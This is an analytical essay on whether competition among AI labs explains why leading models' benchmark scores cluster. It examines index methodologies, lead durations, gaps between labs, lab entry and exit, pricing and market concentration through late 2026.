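# Does competition among AI labs explain why the leading models score so close together?

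## What a frontier chart shows and what has to be explained

An AI lab is an organisation that trains its own general-purpose AI models. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Labs release new models every few months, and outside evaluators give them the same tests and publish the scores. A frontier chart plots these scores over time. Each lab has its own line, which steps up when the lab releases a model that beats its previous best. The frontier is the best score any model has reached by a given date, so it follows the upper edge of all the lines.

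Globaia, a group that makes data visualisations, publishes a typical frontier chart. Its frontier starts at 122 points with OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and reaches 174 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. In between, the record moved from one lab to another 12 times. The testing company Artificial Analysis wrote in its *Q3 2025 State of AI Highlights Report* (2025) that four labs led its ranking and that over a dozen others, mostly Chinese, were "mere months behind". This pattern of small differences in measured capability between the best models of different labs at the same date is called "clustering".

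Observers disagree about why the leading models score so close together. Artificial Analysis tends to describe the situation in terms of competition, which was "fiercer than ever" in its *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) and had "only intensified" by its *2025 Year End State of AI Highlights Report* (2026). On this view, nobody stays ahead because more well-funded labs are racing harder. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* instead describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead and the others close the gap by working out what it did and replicating it, partly through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) points to the tests, which separate the top models poorly.

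These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen after a wave of mergers. If competition keeps the labs' scores close, the leader should pull ahead. If shared methods keep them close, the remaining labs should score about as close together as before.

### Three ways to put a model on the chart

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, from November 2026, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The tests within a category carry different weights. FrontierCode 2.0, which tests making changes to open-source software, counts for 15% of the index, and Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, counts for 10%. Averaging can hide large differences between labs.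 If one lab leads another by ten percentage points on FrontierCode but trails it by fifteen on Terminal-Bench, each difference is worth 1.5 index points and the two cancel out.

The distance between labs also depends partly on how scores are scaled. AA-Briefcase, a test built from long office projects, rates models by comparing their work. To include that rating in its index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. The test has a weight of 15%, so a lead of 100 rating points becomes 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have made it 1.5 points, with no change in any model.

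Artificial Analysis occasionally replaces the component tests in its index, which makes scores harder to compare over long periods. Globaia stopped using the index for its chart because version 5 covered only the newest models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now has a separate statistical index for progress over time, but the weighted average is still used to rank each lab's best model.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a statistical fit across many tests. It deals with the problem that different models have often taken different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows a technique called item response theory from education, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. The idea is to estimate the ability of the students and the difficulty of the papers together. A high mark on a paper that defeated other strong students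 is evidence of more ability than the same mark on an easy one. For AI models the equation is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all three from the scores alone, without release dates or computing power, and gives each model a central value and a 90% interval.

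A benchmark's slope determines how much a small ECI lead changes the expected score. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. Near the middle of the curve, a two-point ECI lead therefore raises the expected score by about four percentage points on WeirdML and ten on ARC-AGI.

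Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful, according to Epoch's guide to the index. Two labs can score the same on the index but differ widely in how well their models do the work a particular customer wants. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding test, while several of them did worse than predicted on a test involving images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted.

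Arena ratings come from votes. A user puts a question to two anonymous models, reads both answers and picks the better one. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the method that turned over 130,000 such votes into a ranking. The group first used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after every game, and then moved to the closely related Bradley–Terry model, which takes all the votes at once and finds the ratings that make them most likely. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. If one model's rating is d points above another's, the probability that it wins is:

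P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 25 points means a predicted win rate of about 54%, and a lead of 100 points means about 64%. In LMSYS's table of December 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo was 99 points above Anthropic's Claude 2.1, so users would have preferred it in nearly two contests out of three. The blogger realcwl (2024), in *You don't know LMSYS*, used the August 2024 leaderboard to calculate a predicted win rate of 51.87% for an experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro against GPT-4o, which corresponds to a lead of about 13 points.

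The ratings have no natural zero. LMArena's *Extended Arena* calls the step that moves them into the familiar chess range "purely cosmetic". One model can therefore be 25 points above another, but it makes no sense to call it 2% better. Votes also measure what users like, which may differ from what a model can do. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, mentions research suggesting that a high Arena place may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

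Whether two scores count as close depends on the scale. The essay *General capability* shows the same progress as a shallow, straight line on the ECI and as a steep curve on another measure. Epoch noted that, when it launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes half the time. At that rate, a two-point lead that looks trivial on the chart would mean completing tasks about a third longer.

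### Four meanings of "clustered"

How close together the leading models score depends on which models count as leading. For July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives these scores for the best model from each of six labs: Anthropic 60, OpenAI 59, Moonshot AI 57, SpaceXAI 54, Z AI 51 and Meta 51.

Clustering can mean a small gap between the top two models. That gap was one point, down from four in early June. But in June the runner-up to Anthropic's leading model appears to have been its own Claude Opus 4.8, at 56, so the nearest other lab was at least four points behind.

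Close scores can also mean that many labs fall within a band. Six labs had a model above 50, up from two in early June, six weeks before. That count depends on the cutoff, since two of the six were at 51 and only four had a model at 52 or higher.

A third meaning is a short lag between the frontier reaching a score and another lab reaching it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on 9 June with a score of 60, and Moonshot AI reached 57 on 16 July. Fable 5's four-point lead implies that it was the first model to pass 57, so Moonshot's lag at that level would be a little over five weeks.

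Last, clustering can mean that each leading model stays first for only a short time. Fable 5 had been first since 9 June and had not been overtaken.

A follower's gap in score is roughly its lag in time multiplied by the frontier's speed. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other on their original scale, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. Dividing the gap by that speed gives a lag of a little over four months, in line with their own reading that the leading labs were probably a few months apart. If the frontier started rising twice as fast and every follower stayed the same number of months behind, the score gaps would double, so a chart could show labs moving apart even though none had become slower to catch up.

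How long a lab stays in first place also depends on when labs release their models. The lead changed twelve times between March 2023 and November 2026, making thirteen spells in first place that averaged about three and a half months. In early 2025, Artificial Analysis put the typical interval between a lab's frontier releases at three months. Equally strong labs that took turns releasing models would swap the lead often, even if no lab was gaining on another.

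### Competition as cause, effect or side effect

Competition among labs includes both entry and rivalry. Entry is the arrival of another lab with a model near the frontier. Rivalry is the extra or redirected effort that a lab makes because of what other labs have done. Either can occur without the other, but evidence of one is often mistaken for evidence of both. The July scores are evidence of entry but not of rivalry, since all four labs that launched in those eight days might have done so even without competitors. Showing rivalry requires finding a lab that changed its spending, research or timetable in response to another.

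It would also be circular to cite close scores as evidence of competition and then cite competition to explain them. According to Scientific American, Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the top Arena model scored about 12% above the tenth in early 2024 and only 5% above it a year later. (The percentages depend on where the Arena puts its zero.) The index described the frontier as "increasingly competitive — and increasingly crowded", which is fair enough as a description. But explaining the close scores by competition requires separate evidence of entry and rivalry, such as budgets, hiring or launch dates that moved.

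Even if that evidence exists, and competition grew in the same years that the scores converged, the close scores could have caused the competition. When two models are nearly equal, a customer loses little by switching, so each lab has a reason to cut prices and release its next model sooner. Investors who see newcomers catch up within months also have a reason to fund another one. Close scores therefore make a price war possible, whatever caused them. The prices in July 2026 fit this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5 and cost $1.04 per index task, compared with $2.75 for Claude Fable 5.

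A third factor could also produce both competition and clustering. If useful methods circulate freely and anyone with money can buy the chips, it is easier both to start a lab and to match the leader. Competition and clustering would then rise together, but a drop in competition would barely change the clustering. The most useful evidence comes from cases where one suspected cause is present without another, such as a lab with plenty of money and a strong motive to win that falls behind, or a group with no commercial stake that keeps up.

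### A short list of suspects

Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who became a White House adviser on AI, listed the main candidate explanations in a very short post after talking with researchers at frontier labs. He names intense competitive pressure, a similar pool of ideas and research directions, and roughly similar access to capital and computing infrastructure. His example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other labs soon followed with reasoning models, some of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Krishnan observes that companies in many other technology industries keep an advance to themselves for longer.

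Krishnan's metaphor is the four-minute mile. Nobody ran one until Roger Bannister in 1954, and five more runners managed it within two years. Krishnan uses it to illustrate all three causes, but it fits the shared ideas best, because milers had been racing each other long before 1954 and Bannister added proof that it could be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* uses the same image for spillover, the passage of one lab's methods to others, and adds that labs which learn of a breakthrough "pour effort into reimplementation". The o1 episode involved both spillover, in the news of the breakthrough, and rivalry, in the effort that news set off, so we can't tell from it which mattered more.

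Krishnan doesn't say how much each cause matters, and his causes overlap. He lists money as a separate cause, but some of it is there because investors want a stake in the race. Distillation could be grouped with shared ideas, but it differs from reading a rival's paper because the follower trains directly on the output of the leader's model.

Tests can make real differences between models look smaller on the chart. When the best models all score near the maximum, which is called saturation, a test no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known science test, from its index that September for this reason. Labs can also tune their models to popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, open-weight models could be further behind closed models than they look.

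A frontier chart also leaves out release decisions. It shows only the models that labs have chosen to release, which may not be their best. Globaia reports that when METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic in autumn 2026, it worked partly from the benchmark scores of unreleased models. A lab with a large internal lead can therefore look level with its rivals until it releases its best model. A lab can also bring its launch forward when it hears of a rival's, which is a form of competition even though it doesn't improve the model.

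## How closely the leading models are clustered, from 2023 to late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no model scored higher on the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took first place between then and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 held it the longest, for 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two possible explanations for these figures. GPT-4 may have been an outlier at launch that rivals needed a long time to match, or competition may have become "much fiercer" since then. The scores behind the count fit the first explanation better.

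### How long a lead lasts

In eight of the 17 changes of leader, one OpenAI model replaced another. For example, in March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro replaced GPT-5.3 Codex after four weeks. In the other nine, the new leader came from a different lab. These counts come from applying the same counting rule to Epoch AI's list of model scores and release dates as of 1 September 2026, which again gives 17 successors to GPT-4.

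The top of the chart looks much more stable when counted by lab. OpenAI held first place for 1,020 of the 1,183 days (86%) between GPT-4's launch and 9 June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took over. Anthropic and Google are the only other labs that have led. Before then, Anthropic had led twice, for 40 and 84 days, and Google had led twice, for 16 and 23 days.

Stays in first place haven't kept getting shorter. Of GPT-4's successors, 16 had lost first place by June 2026, and the median stay was about seven weeks for both the first eight and the last eight. Turnover sped up once, when GPT-4 lost the lead, and then held steady for more than two years. It may have sped up again since. Globaia's count of 12 changes of lead between labs by November 2026 would mean three in the five months after Fable 5's launch, but three is a small number and Globaia's scores may differ slightly from Epoch's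 September list.

Some of these lead changes are also too small to trust. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the 90% interval for its score runs from 122 to 129. Epoch counts any increase as a new leader, and says several periods in the lead would be moderately longer if it required a statistically significant difference.

Even the order of the models can change retroactively, because Epoch AI fits all the scores jointly and new results for some models can change the scores of others. In the June data, GPT-5.5 Pro was still first with 161.3 points, and Claude Fable 5 had 161.0. By September, Fable 5 had 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7. Whether Anthropic took the lead in June 2026 therefore depends on which month's data one uses.

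### The gap behind the leader

The table below uses the September list to show how many ECI points each lab's best model was behind the leading lab's as of 15 August each year.

| 15 August | Leading lab (score) | Second lab | Third lab | Fifth lab | Eighth lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI (126.2) | 5.1 | 9.4 | 12.6 | 26.2 |
| 2024 | Anthropic (130.0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| 2025 | OpenAI (150.0) | 3.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 14.7 |
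| 2026 | Anthropic (162.5) | 0.8 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 7.3 |

The 2023 row is the least certain, because few benchmarks cover the older models. The third lab in that row is Stability AI, whose entry was a further-trained version of Meta's Llama 2. Without that entry, the fifth lab would have been 22 points behind. Either way, every gap in the table shrank a lot between 2023 and 2024.

In August 2024 the leading labs were as close together as they have ever been on this measure, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Google all within three points. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September. By the time the full version of o1 came out on 17 December, OpenAI led second-placed Google by 7.5 points.

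That lead shrank quickly. The Chinese lab DeepSeek cut it to three points with its reasoning model R1, released on 20 January 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut it to less than one on 24 February, ten weeks after o1. In 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro put OpenAI 5.8 points ahead of Anthropic on 23 April, and Claude Fable 5 erased that lead in under seven weeks. The gap between the top two labs therefore has no clear trend after 2024. It widens when one lab has a big release and narrows when another lab responds, so its size depends on the week it is measured.

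The third-ranked lab, however, fell further behind the leader, from one point in August 2024 to four a year later and five in August 2026. Meanwhile, the eighth-ranked lab came closer than ever. By August 2026, the labs had split into two groups. Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a point apart at the top. Moonshot AI, Google, Alibaba, SpaceXAI (which Epoch lists as xAI), DeepSeek and Meta were more than four points below them and within 2.2 points of one another.

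Because of this split, different cutoffs give opposite answers about how many labs are near the frontier. Counting the leader, the number of labs within eight points went from two in 2023 to seven in 2024, five in 2025 and eight in 2026. The number within five points went from one to six, three and then two. Moonshot and Google missed the five-point cutoff in 2026 by less than half a point, so the exact counts don't mean much. Still, the number of labs has grown since 2024 only under the eight-point cutoff.

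### How far behind in time

The gap in points widened partly because the frontier began to advance faster. Epoch's fitted trend rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models, up from 6 for earlier models, so a lab's gap would have more than doubled even if it stayed the same number of months behind.

Between August 2024 and August 2026, the gap between the frontier and the fifth lab grew from 2.8 to 6.1 points, but the lag in time grew by only about five weeks. In August 2024 the fifth lab was Google. The frontier had passed its best score, 127.2, on 9 April, a little over four months earlier. In August 2025 the fifth lab was Anthropic, with a lag of four and a half months, and in August 2026 it was Alibaba, with a lag of nearly five and a half months.

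Epoch AI found a similar lag for the best open-weight models, which have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models as a group have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023.

Lags depend heavily on the index, though. Moonshot's Kimi K3 lagged by a little over five weeks on the Artificial Analysis index. On the ECI, it scored 157.3, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed on 5 March, 19 weeks before K3's launch. OpenAI's Pro versions use extra computing power for each answer, so a fairer comparison might leave them out. Excluding them, the first model above K3's score was GPT-5.5, on 23 April, 12 weeks before K3's launch.

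The uncertainty in K3's own score matters even more. Its 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would allow any lag from 12 weeks to seven months if the other models' scores are held fixed. A claim that a lab is "five weeks behind" needs to name the index and probably include a wide margin of error.

### Six labs above 50

Artificial Analysis announced in mid-July 2026 that the frontier had "opened up". Six labs had models scoring above 50 on its index, up from two in early June, and the top three models came from three different labs. For most of the period since late 2022, one or two labs at a time had been at the frontier of the index.

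Both counts come from version 4.1 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 16 June. The update replaced three component tests with newer versions, removed another and changed the weights, partly to separate the frontier models better.

Scores were already close on an earlier version of the index. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) reproduces the scores from 7 June, when at least eight labs had models above 50, all within ten points of one another: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, MiniMax, Xiaomi, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek. Claude Opus 4.8 was first with 61.4. It scored 56 on version 4.1.

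The increase from two labs to six therefore reflects some real improvement, since four labs released models in those six weeks that did better on the same tests than any of their earlier models. But it is also misleading, because the starting count was low only because version 4.1 had just moved most labs below 50. A reader who compared the published tables from early June and mid-July without noticing the change of version would have concluded that the number of labs above 50 had fallen.

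Whether Google belonged to the leading group in July depended on the index. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro had 57.2 points in the June table, which made Google the third-best lab, but in July Google wasn't among the six labs above 50 on the Artificial Analysis list. On the ECI it was still fourth, ahead of Meta, SpaceXAI and Z AI, which were all among those six.

Anthropic's lead over the other labs grew from one point in July to five about six weeks later. After a minor update in August that raised scores slightly, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first with 63. On 1 September it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had measured. The next labs, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, both scored 61.

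Eight days later, GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on both the main index and a separate index for coding agents, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, it entered the index in second place. By then the index had reached version 5, so its scores can't be compared with those from the summer, though the order of the labs at each date still can.

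### The standings in late November 2026

The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI level on the ECI at about 174 each on 26 November, and called the frontier "a two-horse race". Globaia's chart also shows 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

It's also a high score for that date. Epoch's trend from September, extended to 26 November, gives 168.6, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.0 to 174.7. If the fifth lab was still about five months behind, its best model would score around 162 or 163, close to the frontier of late June. That would put it more than 11 points behind the leaders, nearly twice the gap of August, even though the lab hadn't slowed down.

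Arena ratings put the leading models much closer together. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reports that the gap between the first and tenth models fell from 12% in early 2024 to 5% in early 2025. Assuming a top rating of 1,300, those gaps would be roughly 140 and 60 points, and the leader's predicted win rate against the tenth model would have dropped from 69% to 59%. In the overall Arena table for 23 to 29 November 2026, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), the first model had 1,527 points and the tenth had 1,501, a gap of 1.7% and a predicted win rate of 54%.

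The top ten models came from only three labs. Anthropic had six, Google had three and Meta had one, while OpenAI had none. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, ranked 22nd with 1,488 points, but the gap in votes was small. Google's leading model would be expected to beat it in 56% of contests.

Old and new models also score nearly the same on the overall board. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, was seventh with 1,503 points, one point above the new Claude Fable 5.2, though the two are about 19 points apart on the ECI. Either users get little from the newer model's extra ability in ordinary conversations, or they can't see it when they vote. Either way, a small gap on this board is weak evidence that two labs' models can do the same work.

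Arena runs other boards for more demanding work, and the labs' scores are further apart on these. One covers front-end development (building the parts of a website that users see). Another covers agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and measures net improvement as a percentage instead of giving a rating. The table gives each lab's best score and its rank among all models on the board.

| Board | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | Best Chinese lab |
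|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1,507 (5th) | 1,527 (1st) | below the top ten | 1,512 (4th) | Moonshot, 1,488 (22nd) |
| Front-end | 1,822 (1st) | 1,769 (4th) | 1,764 (6th) | below the top ten | Alibaba, 1,752 (9th) |
| Agents | 27.4% (1st) | 18.3% (3rd) | 14.6% (6th) | below the top ten | Alibaba, 7.3% (18th) |

On the front-end board, Anthropic led Google by 53 points, for a predicted win rate of 58%. Alibaba was only 17 points behind Google, and their margins of error overlapped. The agent board was the least clustered of the three. Anthropic's best model was nine percentage points ahead of Google's, well beyond the margins of error, and scored nearly four times as high as the best Chinese model.

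### Who belongs to the cluster

Of these measures, only the gap between the first and tenth models on the Arena's overall board has shrunk every time, and that gap is now mostly between models from one or two labs. The time a model spends in first place and the fifth lab's lag each shrank once and then stayed about the same. The gap between the top two labs has opened and closed repeatedly. On the ECI, the third lab has fallen further behind the leader since 2024, while the labs below it have moved closer together.

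The frontier in late 2026 can fairly be described as a group of three labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rather than one cluster of a dozen, though Google's place is less secure than the other two labs'. In August, the ECI had two labs in front and six close together behind them. On Artificial Analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic traded places. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had models in the top ten of Arena's agent board.

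Other labs can still match the leaders on individual tests. One example is GDPval-AA, a test of knowledge work that is part of the Artificial Analysis evaluations. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 92 rating points behind the leader on it. On a slightly newer version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 1,866, Meta's Muse Wonder 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are practically equal. But Moonshot is still a long way behind on some other kinds of work. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 24th on Arena's agent board, with a score of 3.9% against 27.4% for Anthropic's best model.

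## How many labs compete, and whether competition has intensified

The competition explanation assumes that more well-funded labs are competing than a few years ago, or that they are competing harder. A count of the labs near the frontier can't test this by itself, because it is based on the scores being explained. Other evidence includes the labs that entered and didn't reach the frontier, the prices customers pay, and how revenue, capital and computing power are divided among labs.

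### Which labs are on the chart

Twelve labs regularly appear on frontier charts: five American, six Chinese and one French. The table gives the year each first came close to the leaders. Several of the 2024 dates come from *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), which surveyed the market that November. Two of the 2025 dates come from Artificial Analysis' *State of AI*, which lists the labs with frontier capabilities at the end of that year.

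| Lab | Country | First near the frontier | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 2023 | GPT-4, the leader at the start of the chart |
| Anthropic | US | 2024 | First on the Arena in March |
| Google | US | 2024 | First on the Arena in August |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | US | 2024 | Third lab on the Arena in November |
| Meta | US | 2024 | Within three ECI points of the leader in August |
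| Mistral | France | 2024 | Within three ECI points of the leader in August |
| Alibaba | China | 2024 | Close behind the top four on the Arena in November |
| Z AI (then Zhipu AI) | China | 2024 | Close behind the top four on the Arena in November |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | R1, three ECI points behind the leader in January |
| Moonshot AI | China | 2025 | On Artificial Analysis' year-end list |
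| MiniMax | China | 2025 | On Artificial Analysis' year-end list |
| Xiaomi | China | 2026 | Within ten points of the other leading labs on the Artificial Analysis index in June |

There is no agreed standard for "near", and a stricter one would make several of these dates later. Still, most of the growth in the number of close competitors came in 2024, when seven of the twelve labs arrived, compared with only one in 2026.

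### Thirteen labs or thirty-six

Midgard Finance's *AI Model Tracker* charts the Arena ratings of 13 labs. Six have ranked first at some point since 2023, compared with three on the ECI. A table on the same page ranks 26 labs, of which 12 are American, 12 Chinese, one French and one Canadian. Baidu ranks seventh in the table, and adding it to the twelve labs above would also make 13.

Other inclusion rules give very different totals. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only five labs, all American, because Epoch started with those that have the most computing power and knows the American industry best. Its definition of a frontier developer would also include the leading Chinese labs. Artificial Analysis' year-end chart shows 32 companies with their own models, but some, such as ElevenLabs and Midjourney, specialise in speech or images. *Mapping the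 AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started its search from a list of 36 model providers, which includes Google twice, as DeepMind and as Google AI, and leaves out Moonshot AI, Z AI, MiniMax and Xiaomi. The count of about thirteen labs therefore depends mostly on how far down the ranking one goes.

Some of these labs also own shares in their rivals. According to IBTimes' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals*, Google holds about 13.7% of Anthropic and Amazon about 14.7%. In China, Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan all train their own models and have all invested in Moonshot AI. When Google wins a customer from Anthropic, it gains the sale but its Anthropic shares lose a little value, so it has slightly less reason to compete than a rival with no stake would.

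### Arrivals and departures

Some labs have left the competition while others have joined. Cohere, the Canadian lab in Midgard's table, absorbed Germany's Aleph Alpha in April 2026. Stability AI was third on the ECI in August 2023, and Korinek and Vipra placed the Chinese lab 01.AI close behind the leaders in November 2024. Neither of these two labs is among Midgard's 26. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, but the lab carried on under its new owner.

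Other labs have stalled. Mistral still releases models, but its best one ranked 74th of 383 on the Arena in summer 2026. Meta reorganised its AI work and released no new model from April 2025 until at least the end of that year, but by summer 2026 it had returned to third place among Midgard's labs.

Several new labs have raised large sums without getting near the frontier. Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, was valued at $12 billion in its seed round in July 2025 and released its first production model a year later. In October 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch found that the lab's two models scored 25 and 26 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the top five models scored between 54 and 58. Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs have each raised more than a billion dollars but haven't released a model. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's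 former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, hasn't released one either.

These labs increase competition for researchers, chips and investors' money, but they don't contribute to the clustering of scores. Catching up also seems to have become harder. xAI went from founding to third place on the Arena in 17 months in 2023 and 2024, and none of the newer labs has come close to that. Some are less than two years old, though, and a few are working on something other than language models, so it is too early to call them failures.

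### Why the market might concentrate

Korinek and Vipra give several reasons why the market for AI models might end up with only a few sellers. The first is economies of scale. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so the lab with the most customers has the lowest training cost per customer. The second is economies of scope. A single model can write code, summarise documents and answer questions, so a lab can enter many markets after paying for training once. They also worry that the market could tip, with an early lead reinforcing itself until nobody can catch up, and that a company that owns the cloud or the applications as well as the model can favour its own products, a problem of vertical integration.

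Korinek and Vipra's first draft, from September 2023, described a market with one clear leader, OpenAI. In November 2024, they found "fierce competition". Part of their evidence is the closeness of the Arena scores, which they take to mean that the models are near substitutes. They also have evidence that doesn't depend on scores. Meta was giving its Llama models away, xAI's quick rise suggested that anyone willing to spend enough could enter, and many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compare this pricing to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same product undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of supplying one more unit.

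Bertrand competition, in which firms selling the same product undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of supplying it, is a poor description of the leading labs in 2026. *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026), which summarises a SemiAnalysis report from July 2026, reports that gross margins on API sales (access to models sold for use in other companies' software) had risen above 85%. Under Bertrand competition they would be close to zero. Gross margins leave out the cost of training, so a lab can earn 85% on each sale and still lose money overall. But customers are still paying far more than the running cost, which they would have little reason to do if an equally good model were available at half the price.

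### What falling prices show

Artificial Analysis argues that competition helped lower the cost of every level of capability in 2025. The price of matching o1 fell 128-fold during the year, but most of a fall that size could have come from cheaper technology. Artificial Analysis roughly breaks down the savings behind a similar fall, the 100-fold drop in the price of GPT-4-level capability since 2023. Smaller and sparser models cut the computation needed to about a tenth, better software cut that to a third, and newer chips cut the remaining cost to a third. Together, these savings would make a model about 90 times cheaper to run.

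Competition could still explain part of the fall in prices. Rivals give a lab a reason to look for savings and make it harder to keep those savings as profit. But we can't infer how much competition contributed from the size of the fall, because a lab with no rivals would also have had cheaper technology and some reason to lower its prices.

Comparing cheap and expensive models is more informative. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that prices per token (the word fragments that models read and write) halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. Flagship prices had almost no trend. Du sorts the models partly by price, so a flagship that becomes cheap enough may drop out of its group, which would hide some of the decline. Artificial Analysis' data has a similar pattern, though. The price of the best available model fell only gradually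 and in steps.

This is probably because labs compete hard on price once several of them can offer the same capability, and much less on their newest models. DeepSeek's R1, for example, launched at a price 96% below that of OpenAI's o1. Du takes this as proof that o1's price reflected market power, because otherwise nobody could have profitably offered reasoning at R1's price, but this assumes DeepSeek was making a profit. By the next quarter, the price Du reports for reasoning models was back up to $10 per million tokens, compared with R1's $0.55, so the leading labs evidently didn't have to match DeepSeek. Newer flagships may also cost more to run, which would keep their prices up even in a competitive market.

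Low-priced models remained under price pressure through 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in one week that November, Meta released a model for $0.10 per million input tokens, and Thinking Machines and Baidu released lower-cost models.

Parekh notes that Anthropic and OpenAI list their top models at the same price. Equal prices could mean that each lab is matching the other's cuts, or that neither wants to start cutting. Discounts off those list prices suggest real price competition. Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, a Russian-language summary of an article in The Economist, reports that OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the third quarter of 2026, helped by discounts meant to make its products more attractive than Anthropic's. This is some of the clearest evidence of rivalry, because OpenAI changed its prices in response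 to a particular competitor.

### Who gets the customers and the revenue

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of each seller's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal sellers score 2,500. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated an index of about 1,150 for model usage in July 2026, roughly what nine equal sellers would produce. The data comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many labs. The other values in the table are based on shares that other sources published, and these values are minimums because the smaller sellers' shares are partly unknown.

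| What is divided | Date | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage on OpenRouter | July 2026 | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Business usage | End of 2023 | OpenAI, 50% | at least 2,500 |
| Business usage | Mid-2025 | Anthropic, 32% | at least 2,130 |
| Business spending on APIs | 2026 | Anthropic, 55% | at least 3,025 |
| Revenue of 34 AI startups | 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, 89% together | at least 3,960 |

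The figures for business customers come from surveys by Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic. Its 2026 survey is cited here from *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). Between 2023 and mid-2025, the business market became less concentrated instead of consolidating around OpenAI, its first leader. OpenAI's share halved, Anthropic overtook it and Google reached 20%.

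By 2026 the market looked concentrated again, this time around Anthropic. Part of the increase may come from measuring spending instead of usage, since a lab with expensive models gets a larger share of spending than of usage. But Anthropic's 55% share of spending would make the market highly concentrated however the other labs divided the rest.

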